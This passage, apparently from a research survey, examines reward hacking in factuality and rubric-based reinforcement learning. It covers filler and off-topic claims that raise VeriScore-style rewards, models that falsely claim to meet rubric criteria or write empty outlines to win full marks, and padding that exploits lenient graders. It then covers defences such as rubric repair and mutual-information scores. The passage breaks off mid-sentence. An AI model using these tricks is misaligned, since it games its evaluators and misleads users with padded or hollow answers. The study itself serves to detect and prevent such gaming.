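All five methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model Meta used. FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that a program has sorted by factuality. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning with rewards designed for short questions that have a known answer. The fifth method is reinforcement learning with Meta's reward.

The trained models and the untrained one then wrote biographies and answered Alpaca-Fact questions, fact-seeking requests from a general set of user instructions. VeriScore extracted the claims and checked each one against ten web search results. Amatya and colleagues report every score with and without a relevance filter, which stops irrelevant claims from counting as supported.

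The published averages suggest that the filter leaves irrelevant claims in the denominator of precision. On Alpaca-Fact, it cut the untrained model's supported claims by 20% and its precision by 21%, and precision would have fallen much less if the filter had also removed the irrelevant claims from the denominator. A filler claim therefore lowers precision as much as a false one. Suppose an answer has 25 claims, of which 10 are relevant and supported, and the model adds five supported filler claims. Ordinary precision rises from 40% to 50%, but filtered precision falls from 40% to 33%.

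### How much filler the answers contained

For every method except FAITH, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained at least one filler claim. FAITH's biographies contained only one filler claim in total, because its supervised training on short answers had cut their average length from 274 words to 3.

The table shows precision before and after filtering. Each filler count is the difference between the average number of supported claims with and without the filter.

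| Model | Biographies: precision | Filler claims per answer | Alpaca-Fact: precision | Filler claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% → 28.3% | 1.4 | 61.8% → 49.1% | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 33.8% → 29.4% | 0.9 | 62.1% → 50.0% | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 34.3% → 28.4% | 1.3 | 59.8% → 48.4% | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 28.1% → 23.7% | 1.3 | 58.2% → 47.1% | 3.9 |
| Meta's reward | 34.2% → 30.1% | 1.1 | 62.4% → 47.1% | 4.4 |
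| FAITH | 37.4% → 37.2% | 0.0 | 10.1% → 9.7% | 0.0 |

Apart from FAITH, filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The drop was probably larger on Alpaca-Fact because its prompts ask narrower questions. Almost any fact about a person is relevant to their biography, but a claim can be about the subject of a narrower question and still be irrelevant to it.

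For the same reason, a relevance filter removes few trivial or repeated claims when they are about the right person. In one FactAlign biography, VeriScore extracted two claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, one with "a" and the other with "an", and counted both as supported. Core is designed to merge duplicates like these. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted the song titles "One Moment More", "It's That Time Again" and "Come to Jesus" and counted each as a supported claim, although a title alone doesn't assert anything.

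### Biographies of something else

Some answers gave no information about the requested person. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained on Meta's reward wrote that it might have no information about him and described garden designers in general instead. It wrote that they plan gardens, consider the climate and soil, and aim for a certain look, and it named three famous ones. The factual precision term of the reward, F/(T + 1), was 0.93 for this answer, which is the score that thirteen claims, all supported, would produce.

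The same model answered a request about a humorist called Shaolin with facts about the Shaolin Temple in China, including its location and 5th-century origins. That answer scored 0.84. Asked about Alexandre Hohagen, the model explained where the names "Alexandre" and "Hohagen" come from and scored 0.75. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

The reader learns from these answers that the model lacks information, which is better than an invented life story. But that statement adds nothing to the reward. If the answer about Suarez had ended there, it would have contained no claims, and its precision term would have been 0/(0 + 1), or 0. The entire score of 0.93 came from general facts about gardening.

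Two years earlier, *VERISCORE* had dismissed the possibility of such answers. An earlier metric, SAFE, included a relevance check, which its designers justified with the example of a model that mentions the Nile when asked about the Eiffel Tower. (SAFE therefore tries to exclude irrelevant claims, although Amatya and colleagues group it with the metrics that credit them.) The *VERISCORE* team hadn't observed this behaviour in its own experiments and left the check out. That may have been reasonable for ranking the models of 2024, but it meant the metric had no check for irrelevant claims when other teams began to use it as a reward.

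### Why a bonus of 0.1 changes so little

None of the off-topic biographies above earned the judge's bonus of 0.1, but the bonus was too small to matter much. An ordinary biography from the retrained model had about 25 claims, of which about 10 were supported, so its precision term would be 10/26, or 0.38. The bonus would raise its total to 0.48, still far below the 0.93 for the answer about garden designers. The bonus would have to be about 0.55 for the two scores to be equal.

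A model can also gain as much as the bonus without leaving the subject completely. Adding five filler claims to that ordinary biography raises the precision term from 10/26 to 15/31, a gain of 0.10. Amatya and colleagues found that the average reward for the actual answers also rose with the number of filler claims in a biography.

Their first training run had left out the relevance term, and the off-topic biographies come from that run. They then repeated the training with the term included. The results hardly changed:

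- On biographies, filtering lowered precision by 4.4 points without the term and by 4.1 points with it.
- On Alpaca-Fact, it lowered precision by 16.0 points without the term and by 15.3 points with it.
- About 80% of the answers to two sets of short questions received the same grade in both runs, and the differences in accuracy weren't significant.

The judge preferred the retrained model's answers to the untrained model's only about a third of the time, so the bonus contributed an average of 0.03 to a reward of about 0.3.

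The small bonus can't be the whole explanation, because the original Meta team used the same weight and the bonus raised its model's win rate. Meta trained on a much larger scale, updating all of the model's parameters over an entire set of practice questions, while Amatya and colleagues trained a small adapter for 400 steps, 11% of the original number. A bonus too small to outweigh a very high precision score could still favour the better of two ordinary answers, and the effect could build up over thousands of steps. The rerun was probably too short to show this effect.

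### Whether training produced the filler

The formula clearly pays for filler. It is much less clear that the retrained model learned to write filler because of it.

Over the 400 steps, the average reward in successive blocks of 80 was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718. The net rise was 0.014, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. The answers barely changed either. Biographies had a precision of 35.3% and 10.3 supported claims after the initial stage, in which the model imitated good answers, and 34.2% and 10.1 after reinforcement learning. Because the model hardly responded to its reward, it can't have learned much from the reward's flaws.

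The untrained model is the more important comparison. On biographies, the filter lowered its precision by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 points for the model trained on Meta's reward. Amatya and colleagues also report that 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler, which corresponds to the bottom of the range from 178 to 223. Llama may already have offered general information about a related subject when it didn't recognize a name, even before it was trained on the reward.

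The results differ on Alpaca-Fact, where the model trained on Meta's reward lost 15.3 points to the filter, the most of any model, and the untrained model lost 12.7. The trained model also made slightly more filler claims per answer than the untrained one (4.4 versus 4.0). Training may have added some filler on these questions, but each method had only one training run, and the imitation stage could have caused the difference as easily as the reward.

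Longer training runs give better evidence on this point. Chen and colleagues trained with VeriScore for 1,000 steps, using 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 128,000 answers. The rerun covered only 1,600 answers if it used one prompt and four answers per step, as its step counts suggest. The longer run produced the irrelevant and trivially true statements described earlier, and the win rate fell substantially.

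Chen and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, so claims no longer needed support. The model again learned to write correct but less relevant statements, and its win rate fell. The problem therefore doesn't depend on one particular definition of support.

*Only Say What You Know* describes another attempt to train models with a version of Meta's three-term reward. The average F1@K of Llama-3.1-8B over five sets of questions rose from 61.5 to 68.0, a much larger gain than in the rerun. Scores for the Qwen3 models changed less. The smallest model's score fell from 60.6 to 59.9, the middle one's fell from 65.6 to 65.2, and the largest one's rose from 67.5 to 69.2. The Llama result suggests that the reward can change a model substantially under other training conditions. But the scores had no relevance filter, so some of the gain could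 be filler.

### How the choice of K moves the scores

Amatya and colleagues found only one significant improvement in long answers, aside from an artifact of FAITH's very short answers. The improvement was in biographies, where the F1@K after filtering was 0.342 for the model trained on Meta's reward and 0.325 for the untrained model. This small gain depended on the value of K.

Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in the compared models' answers, so adding a model can change every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for the same biographies using the K that each of several groups of models would have produced. The groups ranged from twelve models, including five very terse versions of FAITH, to a single model.

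| Model | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 23 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| Meta's reward, first run | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.382 | 0.347 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score varies by 0.11, more than six times the significant gain, even though its answers don't change. When Amatya and colleagues added their rerun to the group, the median for biographies rose from 20 to 23, and the gain was no longer significant. They kept K at 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact so that one new model wouldn't change all the other scores.

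The ranking of two answers can also depend on K. Suppose a short answer has six claims, all supported, and a long one has 30 claims, 20 of them supported. With K = 5, the short answer scores 1 and the long one 0.80. With K = 20, the short answer falls to 0.46 while the long one stays at 0.80. If most of the models in a comparison pad their answers, the median rises and concise answers get lower scores. *VERISCORE* acknowledges that a model that gives a short answer where one would do is at a disadvantage if other models add background information.

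Evaluators don't agree on which claims to count when setting K. *VERISCORE* defines K as the median number of extracted claims, but *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported ones. The untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 extracted claims and 12.0 supported ones, so the two definitions could give very different values of K.

### What the relevance filter gets wrong

The accuracy of the filler counts depends on the language model that labelled the claims. To check its labels, two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. The sample included 50 claims from each of the six models, spread evenly over the four combinations of supported or unsupported and relevant or irrelevant, with no more than one claim from any answer.

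The researchers agreed with each other about relevance on 84% of the claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed the filter's classification for 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant, so nearly half of the removed claims were relevant.

Under the labelling rules, the researchers had to choose "irrelevant" when in doubt and treat unrequested detail as irrelevant. A more generous reader would presumably have judged even more claims relevant.

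Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops in precision as upper bounds. If the 55% rate applied to every model and both sets of questions, the untrained model's loss would shrink from 6.8 points to about 3.7 on biographies and from 12.7 to about 7.0 on Alpaca-Fact. This correction is rough because half the removed claims in the sample were unsupported, while filler claims are by definition supported, and the filter's error rate for them may be higher or lower.

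SAFE's relevance check had a similar weakness. *VERISCORE* tested it on five texts with 211 claims. The check removed 11% of the claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. The rest were tautologies or weren't claims at all. One question asked what the insides of the most beautiful castles looked like and whether a few were especially beautiful, and the check removed the claim that Castello Maniace in Sicily dates from 1232 to 1239. The researchers considered this claim relevant because it pointed to one such castle, but someone else could reasonably call it padding, since the date doesn't describe the decoration.

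Checking claims against a narrower set of evidence can also exclude off-topic facts. Wikipedia's article on Diego Suarez, for example, is unlikely to explain that garden designers consider the soil. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's own article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long biographies. But the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, a far larger loss than the relevance filter caused. Most of the missing claims must have been relevant facts that the article left out or the program failed to find.

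The audit also found that VeriScore often rejects true claims as unsupported. The researchers agreed with 97% of its decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one. General statements are probably easier to confirm with a web search than obscure details about one person. If so, these errors give filler a further advantage, because a model may get no credit for a true and useful detail.

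Using the relevance filter in training would remove the reward for filler, since irrelevant claims lower the filtered score. But the trained model would also lose credit for useful details that the filter wrongly removes. It might learn to write only what the labelling model readily recognizes as an answer, and leave out the context a reader needs to understand it.

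## Rubric rewards and answers that pack in more claims

A reward that counts supported claims increases when a biography of Diego Suarez includes facts about garden designers. A rubric reward instead gives credit only for meeting criteria that a person or a language model wrote for each prompt before training. During training, another language model, the grader, checks every answer against these criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 already train with such criteria.

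### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive if it describes something desirable and negative if it describes a fault. The grader outputs gₖ = 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

(Σ wₖgₖ over positive criteria + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative criteria) / Σ |wₖ| over all criteria

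An answer gains by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the listed faults. Because the reward is a sum, an answer can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose a rubric for the question about reopening the bridge has five positive criteria. Answer B says no and cites the steel that two of the eight cables have lost. Answer C lists basic facts and adds that safety may depend on conditions.

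| Criterion | Weight | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the bridge is safe | 5 | met | not met |
| Describes the main cables | 2 | met | met |
| Says when the bridge opened | 2 | not met | met |
| Mentions the traffic it carries | 2 | not met | met |
| Notes that safety depends on conditions | 2 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 0.54 | 0.62 |

C wins despite missing the criterion with the highest weight. The fault is in the rubric, since the grader made no mistake. A careless grader could also accept C's remark about conditions as a verdict on safety, which would raise C's reward to 1. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured rubric faults and grader errors separately.

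### Graders that accept the right topic

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each run used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were too generous. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

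A model under training can learn to exploit that generosity. Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the grader credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The rate is the share of newly gained credit, weighted by criterion, that all three panel models reject. With the weak grader, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger versions of the model, trained on medicine with the weak grader, showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

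This rate could rise without any new trick, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. A separate check is the models' scores on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports that this model lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and roughly stayed there. Continued training with the weak grader therefore did make the answers worse.

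Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In the largest group, 32.9%, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Another 21.1% were failures of topical alignment, in which the grader checks that an answer is on the right subject but not that it makes the required claim. For example, one medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A grader that checks only the topic might accept any remark about blood volume in pregnancy.

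If a criterion requires an answer to state how much steel the bridge's cables have lost, such a grader might credit the claim about the 212 readings. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same, so a stronger grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much graders depend on the required content by deleting it. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met it but leave the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content changed these graders' decisions surprisingly little, though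 some of the remaining credit may have been deserved if GPT-5.5 left traces of that content behind.

### Claiming to have met the rubric

A model can get credit for content it only claims to include if the grader doesn't require the content itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this in a model trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint on spacing. The model described a derivation without giving one, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and wrote that it "meets the rubric criteria". The answer received full marks, while another model's answer that gave formulas scored 0.648.

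Such language became steadily more common during training. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. The team had the same grader regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims of compliance alone. The average score over all answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The habit may have started before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those answers already contained claims of compliance, which the reward then reinforced. They trained a second model by having it write its own text and match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading those lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889.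 The team didn't regrade the other answers, so the small drop doesn't show how the others would have scored under the stricter instructions.

Removing the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In that run, the model learned to write outlines that named the details an answer should contain without supplying any of them. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it produced notes such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and got 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

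### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

A perfect grader would stop these tricks, but it would still reward Answer C in the bridge example. To look for that kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the one trained on medicine under the strong grader, using 500 prompts. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

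| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics may explain why only completeness improved. A language model sorted their 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any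 medical answer regardless of the case.

The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). For absence criteria, the correlations with length and number of claims were close to zero. These results don't prove that the presence criteria caused the growth, because presence scores and length both rose during training and would be correlated even if something else drove both.

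Factual correctness seems to have fallen mainly because the trained model made more claims. The rating scale counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two mistakes and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer can get a lower rating even if the same proportion of its claims are wrong. Presence scores had almost no correlation with the proportion of wrong claims (−0.01). The extra errors are still bad for a patient, who has more false statements to act on.

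The judges had good reasons to dislike padding, but they were also told to look for it, which may also have biased the comparison. Their instructions were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. "Rubric-free" thus means only that the judges didn't see the criteria used in training.

The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions and found smaller declines, of 0.42 in factual correctness, 0.27 in relevance and 1.38 in conciseness. The paper links this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give presence criteria 76.1% of the weight. But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges couldn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller declines. A simpler explanation is that the answers to these questions grew by a factor of only 1.7, instead of 2.8.

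Rubric rewards don't always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that answers averaged 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) before training, 425 after training with human-written rubrics and 364 with the paper's own reusable criteria. It also warns that shorter answers can still contain shortcuts. Length is therefore a poor test of whether a model is gaming its rubric.

### Better graders and earlier stopping

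Using the strong grader instead of the weak one cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best of these runs, in science, the trained model beat its untrained version in only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons. A grader that no longer gives false credit still can't penalize padding that the rubric doesn't mention.

*MetaRubric* has the grader score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and uses the lowest of the three scores. The total is then multiplied by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the ratings for relevance, coherence and concision, so a badly padded answer can lose up to half its reward. With the full method, which also revises the rubric during training, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0% for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, against 10.6%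 after ordinary rubric training. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. Every version that Fan and Yoon tested kept the Q factor, so the results don't show whether it deters padding.

Stopping early is another option, since quality often peaks partway through training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to spot the peak without using a panel. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became once they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. It tracked the panel's rubric scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. But the panel's scores also depend on the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

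### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the rubric during training to make it harder to game. At each training step, the method ignores a random share of the criteria for each prompt, always keeping at least three. A template that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", therefore earns its reward only some of the time. Within a step, the method scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

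The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade their answers to questions from other datasets. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Share dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
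| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline late in training but did not prevent it. In science, the version with 50% dropout still averaged 12 points below its own best score. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better science model than training with dropout for 600 steps. Each setting had only one run.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, and it improved the scores further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a prompt's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% in medicine, against 28.2%).

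Randomly dropping rubric criteria (dropout) seems to work better against fixed templates than against answers that pack in claims. If most of a rubric's criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, most of a random half usually will too, so an answer that mentions everything the rubric might cover will do well whichever criteria remain.

### Repairing the rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a judge confirms the defect. Another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The revised rubric also checks the location.

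Repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. In reinforcement learning, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The most relevant result for padding is from Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval, where the strongest competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate (40.0% to 39.6%), but the repaired rubrics led after a correction for length (33.6% to 31.9%). This is indirect evidence that the model relied less on long answers. *Rubric Armor* didn't measure padding itself, and a true but useless paragraph would prompt a repair only if the judge considered it a serious defect.

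Rubrics are also hard to repair because, as Mahmoud and colleagues describe, they can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be wrong or irrelevant. Negative criteria catch only the faults that someone thought of, and some even reward adding content. In a HealthBench rubric for a question about neck pain, an answer loses 5 points if it doesn't advise seeking professional help when certain symptoms get worse, so a model can avoid the penalty by adding a sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding negative criteria aimed at specific faults, but they didn't test this.

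If developers put much more weight on avoiding faults, the formula could favour vague answers again. With half the weight on negative criteria, "That may depend on conditions" could score 0.5 because it commits none of the listed faults. The version Wang and colleagues use avoids this by subtracting points for faults and giving none for their absence.

Another fix is to keep the criteria but change how they add up to a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets all the criteria in a group and avoids a specified failure. In the bridge example, a group could combine the verdict on safety with the description of the cables. Answer C would then lose its credit for mentioning the cables, and B would win by 0.54 to 0.46. In medical tests, training on the usual sum made answers less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured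 by separate physician criteria. Grouping the same criteria recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none, so the choice of what to include evidently mattered more than length.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding most directly. It treats the usual rubric score as a form of recall and adds a precision term, which requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct. A model trained on the usual score beat its untrained version in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. With the precision term, it won 68.0% and 74.1%, and its answers were shorter but covered about as much of the rubric. But the method uses the rubric to decide what is necessary. If the rubric for the bridge question asked for the opening year and left out the condition of the cables, the precision term would presumably favor the less useful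 fact.

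## Scoring an answer by the information it shares with a reference

Unlike rubrics, scores based on mutual information don't require anyone to decide beforehand which facts deserve credit. They measure how much an answer and a reference help to predict each other. The reference is another answer to the same question, written independently, and it doesn't have to be perfect. A theorem also limits how much anyone can gain under these scores by rewriting an answer, a guarantee that none of the defenses described so far can offer.

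### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Mutual information is how much knowing one text reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the candidate answer and Y is the reference, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible pairs of texts. The numerator is the probability that x and y are answers to the same question. The denominator is what that probability would be if the two texts had nothing to do with each other, in which case the logarithm is zero. For a single pair, the logarithm equals

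log p(y | x) − log p(y)

or how much more probable the reference becomes once someone has read the candidate. If the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the pair scores 2 bits (using logarithms to base 2). Core's surprisal weights favour any claim that is hard to guess, but here such a claim earns something only if it helps to predict the reference.

The theorem is the data-processing inequality. Suppose someone rewrites the candidate X as X′ without learning anything new about the reference. Then

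I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

A reader who has both X and the rewritten version, X′, knows no more about Y than a reader who has only X, because the reader with only X could have produced X′ without help. A reader who has only X′ can't know more than the reader who has both. So the rewritten text is at best as informative about Y as the original. Paraphrasing an answer, repeating its claims or adding stock phrases can't raise its mutual information with the reference.

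The inequality doesn't stop a model from raising its score by adding new knowledge. A model that adds the year a bridge opened is drawing on its memory, not just rewriting its answer, and the year may well appear in the reference.

Scoring by mutual information even works against concise answers. Suppose an answer gives both a verdict on the bridge's safety and a history of the bridge. Deleting the history is a form of rewriting, so it can't raise the answer's mutual information with the reference. A score that measured mutual information exactly would never rank the trimmed answer above the padded one.

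### GEM and GEM-S

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so evaluators have to estimate it. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) does this with a language model's predictions. The model assigns a probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The paper's score, GEM, is the log probability of the reference with the candidate in the prompt, minus its log probability without the candidate. The average of this difference over many tasks estimates the mutual information.

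The main test used peer reviews of scientific papers. Because writing style also affects the probabilities, GPT-4o first rewrote each review as short lines that begin "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests".

A variant, GEM-S, also puts a synopsis z, such as the paper's abstract, in both prompts:

log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | z)

The candidate now gets credit only for what it adds to the synopsis. The table shows how several changes to human reviews of 300 machine-learning papers affected the average scores, in standard deviations. The judge, GPT-4o, had the full text of each paper.

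| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by one written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Stock introductory sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge preferred reviews by a model that had never seen the papers. GEM-S penalized these reviews about three times as heavily as GEM did, presumably because much of their content was already in the abstract. In a separate test on student reviews, GEM-S agreed with an instructor's grades almost as well as the judge did (a rank correlation of 0.48 versus the judge's 0.54).

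But the resistance to manipulation depended on which model condensed the reviews in the cleaning step. With Llama 3.2 in place of GPT-4o, adding stock sentences raised GEM by 0.14 and GEM-S by 0.11. The true mutual information can't have risen, so these increases must come from errors in the estimate.

### Asking whether two texts share a source

GEM requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, proposed a score that needs only a language model's verdicts. The model, called the critic, reads two responses and decides whether they come from the same source, such as the same news article. Some of the pairs do, and the rest are shuffled so that they don't. The score, TVD-MI, is the share of same-source pairs the critic classifies correctly, plus the share of shuffled pairs it classifies correctly,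 minus 1. If the critic is right about 90% of the same-source pairs and 80% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.7.

This is a lower bound on a relative of Shannon's quantity called total-variation mutual information:

½ Σ |p(x,y) − p(x) p(y)|

It obeys the same inequality but can't exceed 1. Robertson and Koyejo chose it because Shannon information is provably hard to certify. If an evaluator assumes nothing about how the texts are distributed, the amount of information they can certify from a sample grows only with the logarithm of the sample's size.

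In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote translations, summaries and peer reviews under about 30 different instructions, ranging from faithful to deceptive or lazy. TVD-MI clearly separated the good-faith responses from the others in all ten collections. Asking the same model which of two responses was better clearly separated them in nine collections when the model could see the source, but in only four when it couldn't.

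Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways: changing the case of letters at regular intervals, adding tags, adding a string of X's, and inserting short codes throughout. They measured how often each score ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a pair with one deceptive or lazy member, where 0.5 is chance. TVD-MI fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge that could see the source fell as low as 0.54. But TVD-MI's raw score rose under all four alterations, and rose most, by 0.11, with the inserted codes. The program had derived these codes from the context, so they may have helped the critic match the texts even though they were useless to a reader.

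A text can also identify its source without being very informative about it. Lazy peer reviews, based on a few sentences of notes, scored 0.894 on TVD-MI, close to the 0.901 for careful reviews and above the 0.818 for reviews by human experts.

### The 2026 comparison

These experiments used different data and different manipulations. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested both scores and several LLM judges together on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They made six changes that should lower a score:

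- replacing the text with one written for a different task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a model fill the gaps
- writing a new text from limited context, such as a headline and first paragraph
- compressing the text to about a tenth of its length
- reversing its overall verdict

They also made six changes that should not raise a score:

- rephrasing the text
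- adding the same empty sentences to every text
- making its opinions more favourable
- making them less favourable
- making them hedged and noncommittal
- making them extreme

A score fails a degradation test if it doesn't drop significantly, and it fails a manipulation test if it rises significantly. Not every change suits every dataset, so there were 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests.

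| Score | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 10 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 |
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level score | 3 | 0 |

The statement-level score in the last row is new. A language model splits the reference into statements, and a critic decides whether the candidate supports each one. The critic does the same with statements from unrelated references. The published formula gives each verdict a value of +½ or −½, but the halves cancel, so the score is simply

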